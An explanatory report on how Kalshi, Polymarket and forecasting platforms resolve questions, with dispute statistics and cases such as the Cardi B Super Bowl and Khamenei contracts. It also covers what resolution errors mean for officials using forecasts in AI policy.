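# Who resolves the question when prediction markets are used to inform AI governance

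## What resolution is and why a policy reader depends on it

A prediction market lets people trade claims on future events, such as the result of an election or the date a company releases an AI model. The two largest are Kalshi, a US exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and Polymarket, which keeps its contracts on a blockchain. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pose the same kind of question but score people's estimates instead of taking their money. On either kind of platform, a question's resolution is the final decision on its answer. The resolver, which may be an employee, a committee, a crowd of voters or a computer program, makes this decision by applying written resolution criteria. These usually name a resolution source, the publication, dataset or body used to determine the answer.

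Resolution matters to traders because it decides who receives the money. It also matters to officials who never trade, because the market price is a forecast of what the resolver will declare, while officials want to know what will happen in the world. The two are almost the same for a question like "Who will win the match?" but can differ widely for one like "Will an AI system cause a serious accident this year?"

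### How a price comes to stand for a probability

An event contract is a tradable claim that pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if the resolver declares that a stated event happened, and nothing otherwise. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) explains that a Yes contract priced at 40 cents implies a 40% chance. Somebody who thinks the chance is 60% buys, expecting to get back 60 cents for every 40 cents spent. Somebody who thinks it is 30% sells, or buys a No contract for 60 cents. Trading moves the price until nobody with spare money sees a gain worth having.

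Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based markets, that a bookmaker writes a separate contract with each customer, with a payout that depends on the odds when the bet is placed. In a prediction market, by contrast, everyone holds the same contract with the same payout, and only the price varies. Holders can therefore sell to each other at any time before the event, so the price moves as news arrives.

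Reading that price as a probability requires strong assumptions, which *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists: traders are indifferent to risk, share the same starting beliefs and compete freely, and the market has no fees and enough money on both sides. Real markets fail to meet most of these. Prices also depend on how long traders must wait to be paid. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, treat a price as the expected payout multiplied by a discount for the time the trader's money is locked up. Their example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months the No side traded at about 96 cents, which implies a 4% chance of his return if read as a probability. A buyer at that price would earn roughly 4.2%, but only after waiting most of a year, so few people pushed the price higher.

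An official who asks about a rare AI catastrophe several years out may well want to tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance, but the cost of tying up traders' money until the market resolves can alone account for that gap. Interest on traders' deposits, which Kalshi pays and Polymarket now offers on some long-dated positions, reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

Scored platforms avoid the problem because nobody has to lock up a stake. Each forecaster enters a probability, and the platform combines these into one community forecast. Once the question resolves, the platform scores everyone with a formula. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the answer, with Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is Yes and 0.49 if it is No. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports r has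 an expected score of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is lowest when r equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The drawback is that nobody earns a profit by spotting that the crowd is wrong. The formula uses the declared answer, so a forecaster on Metaculus who wants a good score has to predict what the resolver will declare, just as a trader does.

### From listing to payment

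In October 2024 HBO announced a documentary about the identity of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. Its director said in an interview that the film would name someone unexpected. The next day Polymarket listed a question on whom the film would identify, with fifteen names and an "other/multiple" option. Rahman and colleagues report that traders mostly ignored a fake leak of the closing credits and a planted message from a long-dormant account. Traders did react to a CNN report that the director confronts his suspect face to face, which ruled out candidates who had died. A review in Fortune then revealed before the broadcast that the film identified Peter Todd, who was not among the original fifteen. By the end traders had exchanged about $44 million.

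The question was about the film, so whether Todd invented Bitcoin had no bearing on who won the bets. A reader who took the prices as evidence about Satoshi's identity would have misread them.

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) distinguishes three steps that follow once the outcome of a Polymarket question is known. Resolution selects the accepted answer, settlement makes the payout enforceable against the money that the contract holds, and redemption is when a particular holder collects. Polymarket resolves questions through an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it within a set time, two hours according to Gebele and Matthes. A disputed answer can go to a vote. A small program then passes the accepted answer to the contract that holds the money, which records how much each side receives, and holders can claim their dollars.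 On Kalshi, the exchange credits its customers' accounts, so a trader there sees little of this sequence.

The companion paper *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part II* (Nechepurenko, 2026) measures the later steps by linking 108,638 Polymarket questions to their payout records up to 12 July 2026. Of these questions, 99,283 had a payout recorded on the blockchain. One side took everything in 98,871 cases, and the two sides split the money equally in 410, which happens when the resolver finds that neither Yes nor No fits. The median time from the recorded payout to the first paid redemption was 200 seconds.

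So the money moves almost at once, and nobody checks the facts again at any later step. If the resolver gets the answer wrong, traders are still paid according to that answer. Similarly, the formal definition of a market in Rahman and colleagues' survey requires a resolution function that returns one of the listed outcomes at the set time and never changes it afterwards, but it does not require that outcome to be true.

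### A price estimates a ruling

Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that when token holders vote on disputed answers, the market's displayed price mixes beliefs about the event with expectations about how the voters will rule. The same is true of any resolver, and simple algebra shows how much it can matter.

Call the event the reader cares about E, and let P(E) be its probability. Let m be the chance that the resolver rules No although E happened, and f the chance that the resolver rules Yes although it did not. A Yes ruling can come about in two ways. Either E happens and the resolver recognises it, which has probability P(E)(1 − m), or E does not happen and the resolver says Yes anyway, which has probability (1 − P(E))f. If the price q is the chance of a Yes ruling, then

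q = P(E)(1 − m) + (1 − P(E))f

and solving for the quantity the reader wants gives

P(E) = (q − f) / (1 − m − f).

Suppose a market asks whether an AI agent will cause a very costly cyberattack this year, and a Yes contract trades at 20 cents. One version of the criteria requires a government agency to confirm the AI's role before the end of December. Victims keep quiet and investigations run late, so the miss rate m might be 0.6. An agency rarely confirms something false, so the false-positive rate f might be 0.05. The formula then gives a probability of (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.35, or 43%, that such an attack happens. Another version accepts reports in major newspapers, which catches more real cases but also lets in more mistaken ones, say m = 0.3 and f = 0.15. The same price then implies a probability of (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.55, or 9%. These error rates are invented but plausible.

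| m | f | Chance of the event when the price is 20 cents | Lowest and highest price the question can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 and 100 cents |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 19% | 1 and 99 cents |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 43% | 5 and 40 cents |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 9% | 15 and 70 cents |

As the last column shows, the price under the strict criteria reaches at most 40 cents even if everyone knows that the attack has happened, because traders still expect the resolver to rule No most of the time. An official waiting for the forecast to pass 50% would therefore wait indefinitely. Under the same criteria, each one-cent change in price corresponds to a change of almost three percentage points in the chance of the event.

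The values of m and f depend on both the resolver's competence and the gap between the written criteria and what a particular reader has in mind, so they can differ between two readers of the same question. The clearest case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, observe that nobody can cleanly resolve "reaching AGI". Platforms have to substitute something concrete and checkable, which is narrower and easier to achieve. The review concludes that this probably makes the platforms' forecast dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. For a reader who means AGI in the broad sense, f is large even if the resolver never makes an error.

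The formula leaves out fees, the extra return that traders want for bearing risk, the discount for locked money and the occasional even split. More seriously, it treats m and f as known, when a reader has to guess them. The price doesn't help, since it already reflects traders' own guesses. The low rate of disputes, about one in a hundred Polymarket proposals, doesn't settle the values either, because a ruling that follows narrow criteria to the letter may go unchallenged and still differ from what the reader took the question to ask.

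### How a forecast can enter AI policy

An official can use a forecast as background information, as an early warning, as a formal trigger that commits an agency to act when the forecast reaches a set number, or as a way to compare policies. Only the first use has much of a track record.

The CIA, the wider US intelligence community and British government analysts have all run internal prediction markets, though Asterisk (2026) describes all these trials as small. In AI policy, the RAND review uses forecasts as background. It sets Metaculus's forecast for AGI, whose median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, beside expert surveys and models based on computing power. It advises planners to use such forecasts to build scenarios and warns against optimising around a single number. (Language models wrote most of the review's text, with human researchers directing and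 checking it.) Resolution problems matter much less when a forecast is used as background, because the reader can look up the criteria and weigh the forecast against other evidence. But this use also seems to change little. The Asterisk article, written by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, credits the platform with thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years and "minimal institutional impact".

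Early warning has a shorter and more mixed history. Asterisk counts 2,821 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures, with $3.8 billion in trading. It finds them useful for following a crisis already in the news but sees no sign that they detect one beforehand, because too few people trade on a story until it is big. Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 averaged $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a set level, and it resolved Yes. For AI, the RAND review recommends an early-warning system built mainly on measurements, such as the length of task that AI agents can finish alone, and supplemented by forecasts on milestones six to 24 months away.

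Existing formal triggers in AI are based on measured capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that call for stronger precautions when a model shows specific dangerous abilities. No publicly known rule requires a government or an AI developer to act when a market price or crowd forecast reaches a set level. Sarma and colleagues want explicit points at which governments reassess their plans, such as when AI systems carry out more than half of AI research, but they don't propose automatic "trip wires". They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts dispute their significance when a system crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

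A policy trigger tied to a forecast would have all of these problems, because a question is hard to resolve when its threshold is hard to specify. It would also give people who want or fear the policy a reason to move the market price.

Comparing policies is the most ambitious use and the least tested. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to judge which policies deliver what their backers promise, a system he named futarchy. The RAND review argues more modestly that a bare forecast of 20% does not help an official choose, so platforms should ask how the forecast changes under different policies. Metaculus has tried such conditional questions ("If policy X happens, what will outcome Y be?"), but Asterisk reports that the people who might use the answers have not done so.

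If a policy doesn't change the rate of missed events (m) or the rate of false positives (f), resolution errors shrink the difference between the forecasts with and without the policy but don't reverse its direction. The difference equals the true difference multiplied by (1 − m − f). However, AI policies often change m. Suppose a law that requires companies to report AI incidents cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 20% to 15%. Without the law, most incidents stay hidden, so m is 0.6, f is 0.05, and the forecast should be 12%. With the law, m drops to 0.1 and the forecast rises to about 18%, so the law looks harmful even though it reduces incidents.

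### How little trading concerns such questions

All four uses assume that enough informed people are forecasting the things governments ask about, but most trading is on sports. Pew Research Center found that sports made up 80% of Kalshi's volume from July 2024 to early May 2026, and Asterisk puts the share at roughly 90%. Polymarket is more varied, but Asterisk finds that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of its trading.

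Recent growth has not changed this. Combined monthly volume on the two markets rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, and *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes most of the rise to sports. Institutional trading on Kalshi rose more than fortyfold in six months, but an economist cited in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) says combination bets appear to drive most of that growth.

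Asterisk found a few dozen contracts about AI, with about $25 million in total trading. *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi took in nearly $5 billion over the opening weekend of the 2026 football season, 61% of it on combination bets. That is about two hundred times as much in two days, though the ratio is rough because trackers count volume in different ways.

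Asterisk's analysis also gives some reason to think that thin trading makes forecasts less accurate. Higher trading volume was associated with better forecasts among contracts that ran for 90 days or more, but not significantly among shorter ones. The analysis's writer now runs a company that sells AI forecasts and competes with these markets, but the volume figures broadly agree with Pew's.

Most existing AI contracts are bets on which company will have the best model on a given date. Kalshi resolves its weekly version using Arena, a leaderboard on which members of the public vote for the model whose answers they prefer. Traders may forecast that vote very well, but a regulator who wants to know which model is most capable, or most dangerous, needs the answer to a different question.

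## How the wording of a question leads to disputes

A regulator may want to know which AI model is most capable, but a contract's rules can make the market a bet on an Arena vote. Polymarket's help page *Resolution* warns traders that the title only describes the question and that the rules determine the answer. Those rules specify a source, an end date and how to handle unusual cases, and honest readers can disagree about any of these.

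### Where each part of the rules can fail

A hypothetical contract is titled "Will Ruritania ban AI chatbots in schools by June 30?" Under its rules, it pays Yes if the government prohibits pupils in state schools from using AI chatbots by that date, according to the education ministry's website or, failing that, a consensus of credible reporting.

If the ministry bans chatbots only in primary schools, somebody who read the title might consider the ban partial and buy No, but holders of Yes have a case because some pupils in state schools have lost access. A dispute could also arise if parliament passes a full ban on June 20 that takes effect in September, since "prohibits" could refer to either date and the rules don't specify which.

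The deadline is ambiguous in two more ways. If parliament votes at 2 a.m. on July 1, it is still 8 p.m. on June 30 in New York, so unless the rules state a time zone, the two sides can disagree about whether the vote met the deadline. The rules also don't say whether the evidence has to appear by June 30. The minister could sign the ban on June 28 and publish it on July 3. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* describes a dispute that depended on this question. One hour before token holders began to vote, the exchange announced that information published after the deadline could still count.

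A question that names its source can still lead to disputes, because the source can go offline, be posted as a draft by mistake or be corrected later. *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting in the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Kalshi contract on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience, which was to be settled once a major news outlet published the number. The New York Times published a figure minutes after the ceremony without marking it as preliminary, then a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the first figure, so traders who had correctly forecast the final one lost.

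*From Public Evidence to Contractual Outcome* (Nechepurenko, 2026) distinguishes two moments in deciding a question. First decidability is the earliest moment when the public evidence, read under the rules then in force, points to a single answer. Stable decidability is the earliest moment after which the answer stays the same until the exchange makes it final. A correction can reverse the answer between the two, so good rules specify which release counts and whether corrections count. Nechepurenko has not yet measured either moment on Kalshi.

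A question is even more open to dispute if it doesn't name the source that will resolve it. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) dropped a Kalshi contract on AI models from its experiment because the contract's rules named no ranking, and the plausible leaderboards can disagree on any given day.

In the Ruritanian contract, newspapers are the fallback source. Half of them might report a "ban" and half "guidelines", and the rules don't specify how long the ministry must stay silent before the newspapers are used. Edge cases are even harder to settle. For example, a court might suspend the ban on June 29, when whoever wrote the rules had considered only postponement. Broad wording doesn't solve this. A Polymarket contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power also paid Yes if he "is prevented from fulfilling his duties", and Astral Codex Ten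 asks whether being stuck in an elevator for half an hour would qualify.

The platform can still clarify the contract, for example with a note in mid-June that a ban for any age group counts. This makes the rules clear, but it hurts everyone who had traded on the other reading.

A trader can predict an event correctly and still lose the bet on a technicality. In January 2026 US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the US government announced that it would run the country. Polymarket's contract on an invasion required "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and it resolved No. Astral Codex Ten attributes nearly all such cases to honest ambiguity, since nobody can specify every possible outcome in advance. Losing traders are less forgiving. During an $85 million dispute over a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy, which The Defiant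 covered, one critic complained that "whales weaponize ambiguous rules" (whales are traders with very large positions).

The resolution also matters to officials, because the market resolved "No" on an invasion of Venezuela and anyone who later measures its accuracy will score its forecasts against that answer.

### What disputed contracts have in common

In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) tested whether wording matters for disputes, using a near-complete set of 802,863 resolved Polymarket contracts listed between January 2023 and May 2026. They considered only information visible at listing, such as the topic, text, named source and planned duration. The oracle's log was available for 529,408 of the contracts and showed at least one formal challenge for 1,634 of them, or 0.31%.

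The disputed contracts are few but large. They account for 5.8% of all trading in the sample and average about $2.4 million each, compared with $84,404 for all contracts. Large stakes give the losing side a reason to challenge the result. A challenge also keeps the contract open to further trading, so disputes may themselves increase the amount traded.

Dispute rates vary almost fiftyfold with the type of resolution source:

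| Where the answer comes from | Contracts | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial-market data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The contract's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment trackers, such as box-office sites | 475 | 3.79% |

Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that people rarely dispute a source that reports a number and often dispute one that needs interpreting. Contracts on whether a public figure or outlet will mention a certain word fit this explanation well, with a dispute rate of 1.64%. Box-office trackers fit it badly, because they also publish numbers but have a dispute rate of 3.79%. Perhaps this is because a weekend's takings are first published as an estimate, as the Oscars audience was. The box-office rate is also based on only 18 disputes,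 so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2.4% and 5.9%.

These raw rates reflect subject matter as well as wording. A contract about a ceasefire probably has both longer rules and less clear facts than one about a football score. To separate the two effects, Mahrous and Di Pietro used a method from epidemiology for studying rare diseases. They matched each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source, then compared the rules within each matched group. This gave 1,634 cases and 6,520 controls. They express the results as odds, the chance of a dispute divided by the chance of no dispute. Because disputes are rare, the odds are almost the same as the chance itself.

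The most consistent result is that contracts with harder-to-read wording were disputed more often. The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of schooling a text requires. Each additional grade was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute (95% interval 14% to 34%). Starting from a dispute rate of 0.31%, one more grade corresponds to a rate of about 0.38%, and five more to about 0.9%.

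Contracts with at least one edge-case clause, covering something like postponement, cancellation or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Among contracts with such clauses, however, denser coverage went with odds about a quarter as high. Mahrous and Di Pietro interpret this as anticipated ambiguity, meaning that contract writers add a clause when they foresee trouble, so its presence marks a risky contract, and among risky contracts the thorough ones are disputed less. The second result is consistent with the law firm Steptoe's advice that exchanges test their terms against odd cases before trading opens. The measure is crude, though, because it counts stock phrases without assessing whether the clauses are useful.

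Contracts matched on source type can't be used to compare source types, so Mahrous and Di Pietro estimated the effects of source type in separate models that adjust for topic and quarter. The odds of a dispute were 4.93 times as high for contracts with no identifiable source as for those that rely on a mechanical data feed (interval 3.25 to 7.47). Compared with contracts with no identifiable source, the odds were 0.56 times as high for those that rely on a freely accessible public source and 0.18 times as high for those that rely on a paywalled or restricted one. It is odd that contracts relying on the sources fewest people can read had the lowest odds. Paid data services may publish more exact figures, or fewer people may be able to check them and object.

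All of these are associations. Whoever writes a contract chooses its subject, source and rules together, and two contracts within one of the study's forty topics can still differ greatly in difficulty. Mahrous and Di Pietro's own data show how such associations can mislead. One vague phrase was boilerplate that appeared almost exclusively on the main contract of each event, which attracts the most trading anyway. As a result, when they compared contracts within the same event, vague wording was associated with more than 500 times the trading volume. Among contracts with the same structure, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. A platform could isolate the effect of wording by varying it at random across otherwise identical contracts, and Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest experiments of this kind.

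A formal challenge may not be about the meaning of the words. UMA, the project that runs Polymarket's oracle, reports that more than 80% of disputes arise because somebody proposed an answer too early. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* describes a 2025 case. One minute after Denny Hamlin won a race, a trader proposed answers for all 40 drivers. The answers were correct, but the oracle rejected them as premature because NASCAR had not yet finished its post-race inspection. Clearer rules on when a question becomes answerable might prevent some of these disputes. The 23% per grade could partly reflect traders who misread when to propose, as well as traders who disagree about what counts as Yes.

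### Why a good risk score still misses most disputes

Mahrous and Di Pietro also trained a model to rank new contracts by their risk of dispute. It reached an AUC of 0.78, which means that it scores a randomly chosen disputed contract higher than a randomly chosen undisputed one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

If a platform used this ranking to review the riskiest 5% of contracts, its staff would read about 26,500 contracts and find roughly 450 future disputes, but miss the other 1,200 or so. About 1.7% of the reviewed contracts would be disputed, more than five times the average rate. The ranking is decent, but disputes are so rare that more than 98% of the contracts reviewed would be false alarms.

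A platform can therefore use the score to choose which groups of contracts to review more closely, but the score gives little guidance on any single contract. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found that language models given only a contract's rules and dates did little better than chance at predicting whether it would be disputed. The paper concludes that disputes come mostly from how events and reporting unfold afterwards.

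### Why published dispute rates differ

The 0.31% is one of several figures in circulation. An early post by UMA gave 1.67% of more than 22,000 answers, and a later one by UMA about 1.3%. Both cover the whole oracle, which other platforms use as well. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) has about 1.5% of proposals, with no count behind it. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, assembled a database of Polymarket's entire history and arrived at 0.2%. For four of the estimates the counts are public:

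| Counted by | Disputes | Divided by | Up to | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 4,334 challenges | 2,123,464 proposals | September 2026 | 0.20% |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro | 1,634 contracts with a challenge | 529,408 contracts with an oracle log | May 2026 | 0.31% |
| Wen and colleagues | 558 disputed listings | 140,582 listings, open or closed | October 2025 | 0.40% |
| Nechepurenko | 1,604 challenges | 159,447 proposals | November 2025 | 1.0% |

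Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. A contract that traders challenge twice adds two to Nechepurenko's count and one to Mahrous and Di Pietro's, and 253 of Nechepurenko's 1,604 challenges were to a proposed answer that had replaced an earlier one. Wen and colleagues' total includes contracts that were still open, and this lowers their rate because many of those contracts had no proposed answer to challenge.

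The date of the count matters more. Jia and colleagues and Nechepurenko both divide challenges by proposals, yet their rates differ fivefold. If their counts cover the same contracts, subtracting one from the other leaves 2,730 challenges among about 1.96 million proposals between December 2025 and August 2026, a rate of 0.14%. On that assumption, Polymarket's rate has fallen to roughly a seventh of what it was, while the number of proposals has grown sharply.

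Two changes probably contributed. Nechepurenko's figures give a rate of 2.6% on one older version of Polymarket's resolution software and 0.26% on the newest, which allows the oracle's managers to limit who may propose answers. That should cut down on careless early proposals, although the records don't show which questions actually had the limit. Polymarket also lists far more routine contracts than it used to, and some kinds cause very little argument. Only 0.12% of contracts on total scores in sport end in dispute. (Not every routine contract is so quiet. For bets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall in the next 15 minutes, the rate is 0.40%.)

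For an unusual question about AI policy, the 1% dispute rate for contracts without an identifiable source is a better starting point than the 0.2% rate, which is lowered by contracts on football scores.

### Rules that change during trading

Polymarket can publish "Additional context" on a contract after trading has begun. UMA's *What are Prediction Market Clarifications?* (2025) describes these notes as a way to handle unexpected developments. Under Polymarket's policy, the notes cannot change a question's fundamental intent.

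Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications by question creators, on 1,350 of the 185,550 questions listed up to November 2025. Matching each clarification to the oracle's request for an answer gave 1,711 pairs, more than the number of clarifications because a question gets a new request when the first answer fails. In 1,426 pairs, or 83%, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer.

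On Polymarket's modern contracts, the request goes out when the question is listed, so the time between request and first proposal is nearly the whole trading life of the contract. Its median is two to nine days, depending on the software version. The 83% of clarifications made in that period came when people could already have placed bets but before any formal dispute over the answer, so they were not necessarily last-minute changes. Another 13% came after somebody had proposed an answer, including 51 pairs in which the oracle had already settled the request. Nechepurenko's data show only the order of events, not that a clarification ever reversed a settled answer.

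A clarification can move a price even when nothing has happened in the world. One version of the AI cyberattack question requires confirmation by a government agency, and the other accepts newspaper reports. If the true chance of an attack is 30%, the formula puts the price at 15.5 cents under the agency rule and 31.5 cents under the newspaper rule. A clarification that replaced the agency rule with the newspaper rule would roughly double the price, and the jump would look like alarming news to an official watching the chart. A price history is hard to interpret without the date and text of every clarification.

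### The same event under two sets of rules

Different exchanges often list what looks like the same question. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of contracts on the day's highest temperature in New York. Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park, and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport. Suppose a trader buys Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket for "91 degrees or higher", thinking one of them must pay $1. If Central Park reaches 90 and LaGuardia 92, both bets lose. Contracts can also differ in their cutoff times and in their rules for cancellations and appeals. Kalshi and Polymarket both listed Super Bowl contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B "performed", and reached different answers from the same few minutes of television (Steptoe).

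To measure how common such overlaps are, Gebele and Matthes represented each contract by the set of outcomes in which it pays Yes. Two contracts are equivalent if their sets are identical, and one is a subset of the other if it pays Yes in only some of the other's outcomes, as "J.D. Vance wins the 2028 election" does relative to "a Republican wins". They used text-similarity software to find candidate matches and a language model to compare the rules. Leaving out sports, about 6% of 102,275 events on ten platforms had a related listing elsewhere. Even for the most heavily traded of these, prices were typically 2% to 4% away from the level at which a trader could no longer lock in a profit after costs.

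Gebele and Matthes attribute the gap to friction. A trader who holds opposite positions on two exchanges can't cancel one against the other and has to leave money in both until they resolve. Hidden differences in the rules could also explain the gap, and their checks only partly rule this out. They compared the contracts they had labelled equivalent with the stated rules and, where possible, the actual results. They found one false match, the New York temperature pair, which both their software and their human annotator had missed. Checking results can also miss a difference that matters only in rare circumstances, because the two contracts would usually resolve the same way.

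A narrow contract and a broad one on the same subject can be more informative together than either is alone. Suppose a contract that requires an agency to confirm an AI-enabled attack trades at 12 cents, and one that accepts either an agency's confirmation or newspaper reports trades at 30. The 18-cent difference is an estimate of the chance that newspapers will report an attack that no agency confirms, though trading friction can account for a few cents of it.

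## Exchanges that settle their own contracts

Kalshi writes the rules for its contracts and also decides how they resolve. Polymarket's staff do the same on its US exchange, while token holders can make the final decision on its international one. Shepstone (2026) notes in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* that apps such as Robinhood and Coinbase pass their customers' orders to Kalshi, so its rulings also bind those customers.

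### From filed terms to an answer

Kalshi first files a contract's terms with the CFTC. An exchange may certify for itself that a contract is lawful and list it without CFTC review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). The terms are often a template with blanks, such as the performer and the event, so one filing can cover many markets. Kalshi files an amendment to add a resolution source.

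A contract's filed text can differ from what traders see. In August 2025, Kalshi's website named the San Francisco Unified School District as the source for a contract on how many points the San Francisco 49ers football team would score. Kalshi called this a display error, and the filed contract was correct.

The second step is to look up the answer. Under Kalshi's rulebook (Kalshi, 2025), this means comparing the "Expiration Value", which is whatever the source reports when the contract expires, with the "Payout Criterion", which is the set of values that pay Yes. If a contract pays Yes when inflation exceeds 3% and the statistics agency publishes 3.2%, the answer is Yes. Any value outside the set means No.

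Settlement by the exchange works well for published numbers. For cryptocurrency contracts, Kalshi takes a reading every second for the final minute, discards the highest and lowest fifths, and averages the rest, which leaves little room for judgment. Other contracts require somebody to decide whether an event fits a description.

Kalshi's markets team makes the settlement decision. Traders can press a "Request to Settle" button, but the team treats the request as a suggestion. Kalshi usually pays within a few hours of the decision.

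Hard cases can go to the Outcome Review Committee of Kalshi's board. Kalshi's contract terms let it start a review "at its sole discretion" before it pays out, and Shepstone finds no way for a trader to force one. The chief executive chairs the board, and at least 35% of directors must be "public directors", people who, within the past year, have not worked for Kalshi, traded on it or received more than $100,000 from it for professional services. The rulebook generally lets the board's view prevail over its committees, but it exempts the Outcome Review Committee. This gives the committee some protection from the board, though it is still part of the company whose contract it interprets.

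### When the source gives no answer

If the data source for a Kalshi contract is late, Kalshi may postpone the expiration date, and if the source will never publish, Kalshi may bring the date forward. Under Kalshi's terms, contracts on the level of an index resolve to No if data are missing or incomplete. A contract on AI incidents with a similar clause would resolve to No if the responsible agency stopped counting incidents.

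Some contracts pay a market-based price instead. Kalshi pays the "last fair price", which it sets at its sole discretion, if a golfer withdraws before the first round or a league cancels a season before anyone can determine the result. Rule 6.3(c) also lets Kalshi settle any contract at its last traded price if it considers the outcome unresolvable.

Kalshi can also use its emergency procedure to change the rules of a contract that people are already trading. Its rulebook defines emergencies to include fires, wars and bankruptcies, but also any "unusual, unforeseeable or adverse circumstance as determined by the Company". In October 2025 Kalshi used the procedure to change how listed election contracts would resolve. Members had said they expected an answer earlier, without waiting for officials to certify the result or swear in the winner. Earlier payment is convenient, but few people would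 call having to wait for it an emergency. Kalshi expected to reimburse the traders affected.

### Cardi B at the Super Bowl

The best-known use of the last-price rule came in February 2026. Before the Super Bowl, Kalshi ran a market called "Who will perform at the Big Game?", which drew more than $47.3 million in trading, and a similar market on Polymarket drew over $10 million. During Bad Bunny's halftime show, Cardi B appeared briefly among the dancers. She danced and seemed to mouth the lyrics, but had no microphone, and nobody could hear her sing.

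Polymarket resolved its contract Yes. Its rules relied partly on "a consensus of credible reporting", and most major outlets said she had performed. Kalshi's more specific rules excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", so the answer depended on whether she was singing, which viewers could not tell from the broadcast. Kalshi froze trading, invoked Rule 6.3(c) and paid 26 cents for each Yes contract and 74 cents for each No.

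Kalshi's definition was more careful, but it gave a less clear answer because it depended on something viewers couldn't observe. Writers of AI questions face the same choice. "Did the model act without human instruction?" is more precise than "Did newspapers report an autonomous attack?", but it may be much harder to answer from public evidence.

The $47.3 million covers Kalshi's whole halftime market, so less than that depended on Cardi B alone. A trader who had bought Yes contracts complained to the CFTC, alleging that the settlement broke federal law and asking for about $3,700. According to Steptoe, the CFTC distanced itself from the dispute and stressed that exchanges run under their own rulebooks, which the agency doesn't write.

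Anyone measuring Kalshi's accuracy can drop the question or treat 0.26 as the true answer, but the second choice makes the market's final forecast perfect by construction.

### Khamenei and the meaning of "out of office"

Three weeks later the same method caused a larger argument. Kalshi had listed a contract on whether Khamenei would be "out of office" as Iran's supreme leader by a set date. On February 28, 2026, reports emerged that he had been killed, and many traders expected the contract to resolve Yes. Trading continued until Kalshi halted the market, which had by then drawn about $21.7 million.

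The contract had an exception for death. Breen, in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, confirms that the exception was in both the market's published rules and the terms filed with the CFTC. Kalshi therefore paid the last price traded before the death. It also refunded fees and net losses, which the rules did not require. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said no trader lost money, but some traders posted records that they said showed losses. Others argued that Kalshi should have stopped trading sooner and cancelled every trade made after the attack began.

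On March 2 Kalshi filed an amendment to Rule 6.3 that applies the death exception across the exchange. The amendment allows Kalshi to halt trading when it reasonably believes a death has occurred or is imminent, and lets the Outcome Review Committee set a fair value if necessary. Kalshi said the amendment put its existing practice in writing.

Other platforms asked nearly the same question and treated death differently:

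| Platform | Question about Khamenei | Treatment of his death |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Out of office by a set date? | Last price before the death |
| Polymarket | Out as supreme leader by February 28? | Counts as Yes, but traders disputed whether enough outlets had confirmed it in time |
| Gemini | Will he remain leader through March 31? | No |
| PredictIt | Will he vacate the office by May 1? | Yes |

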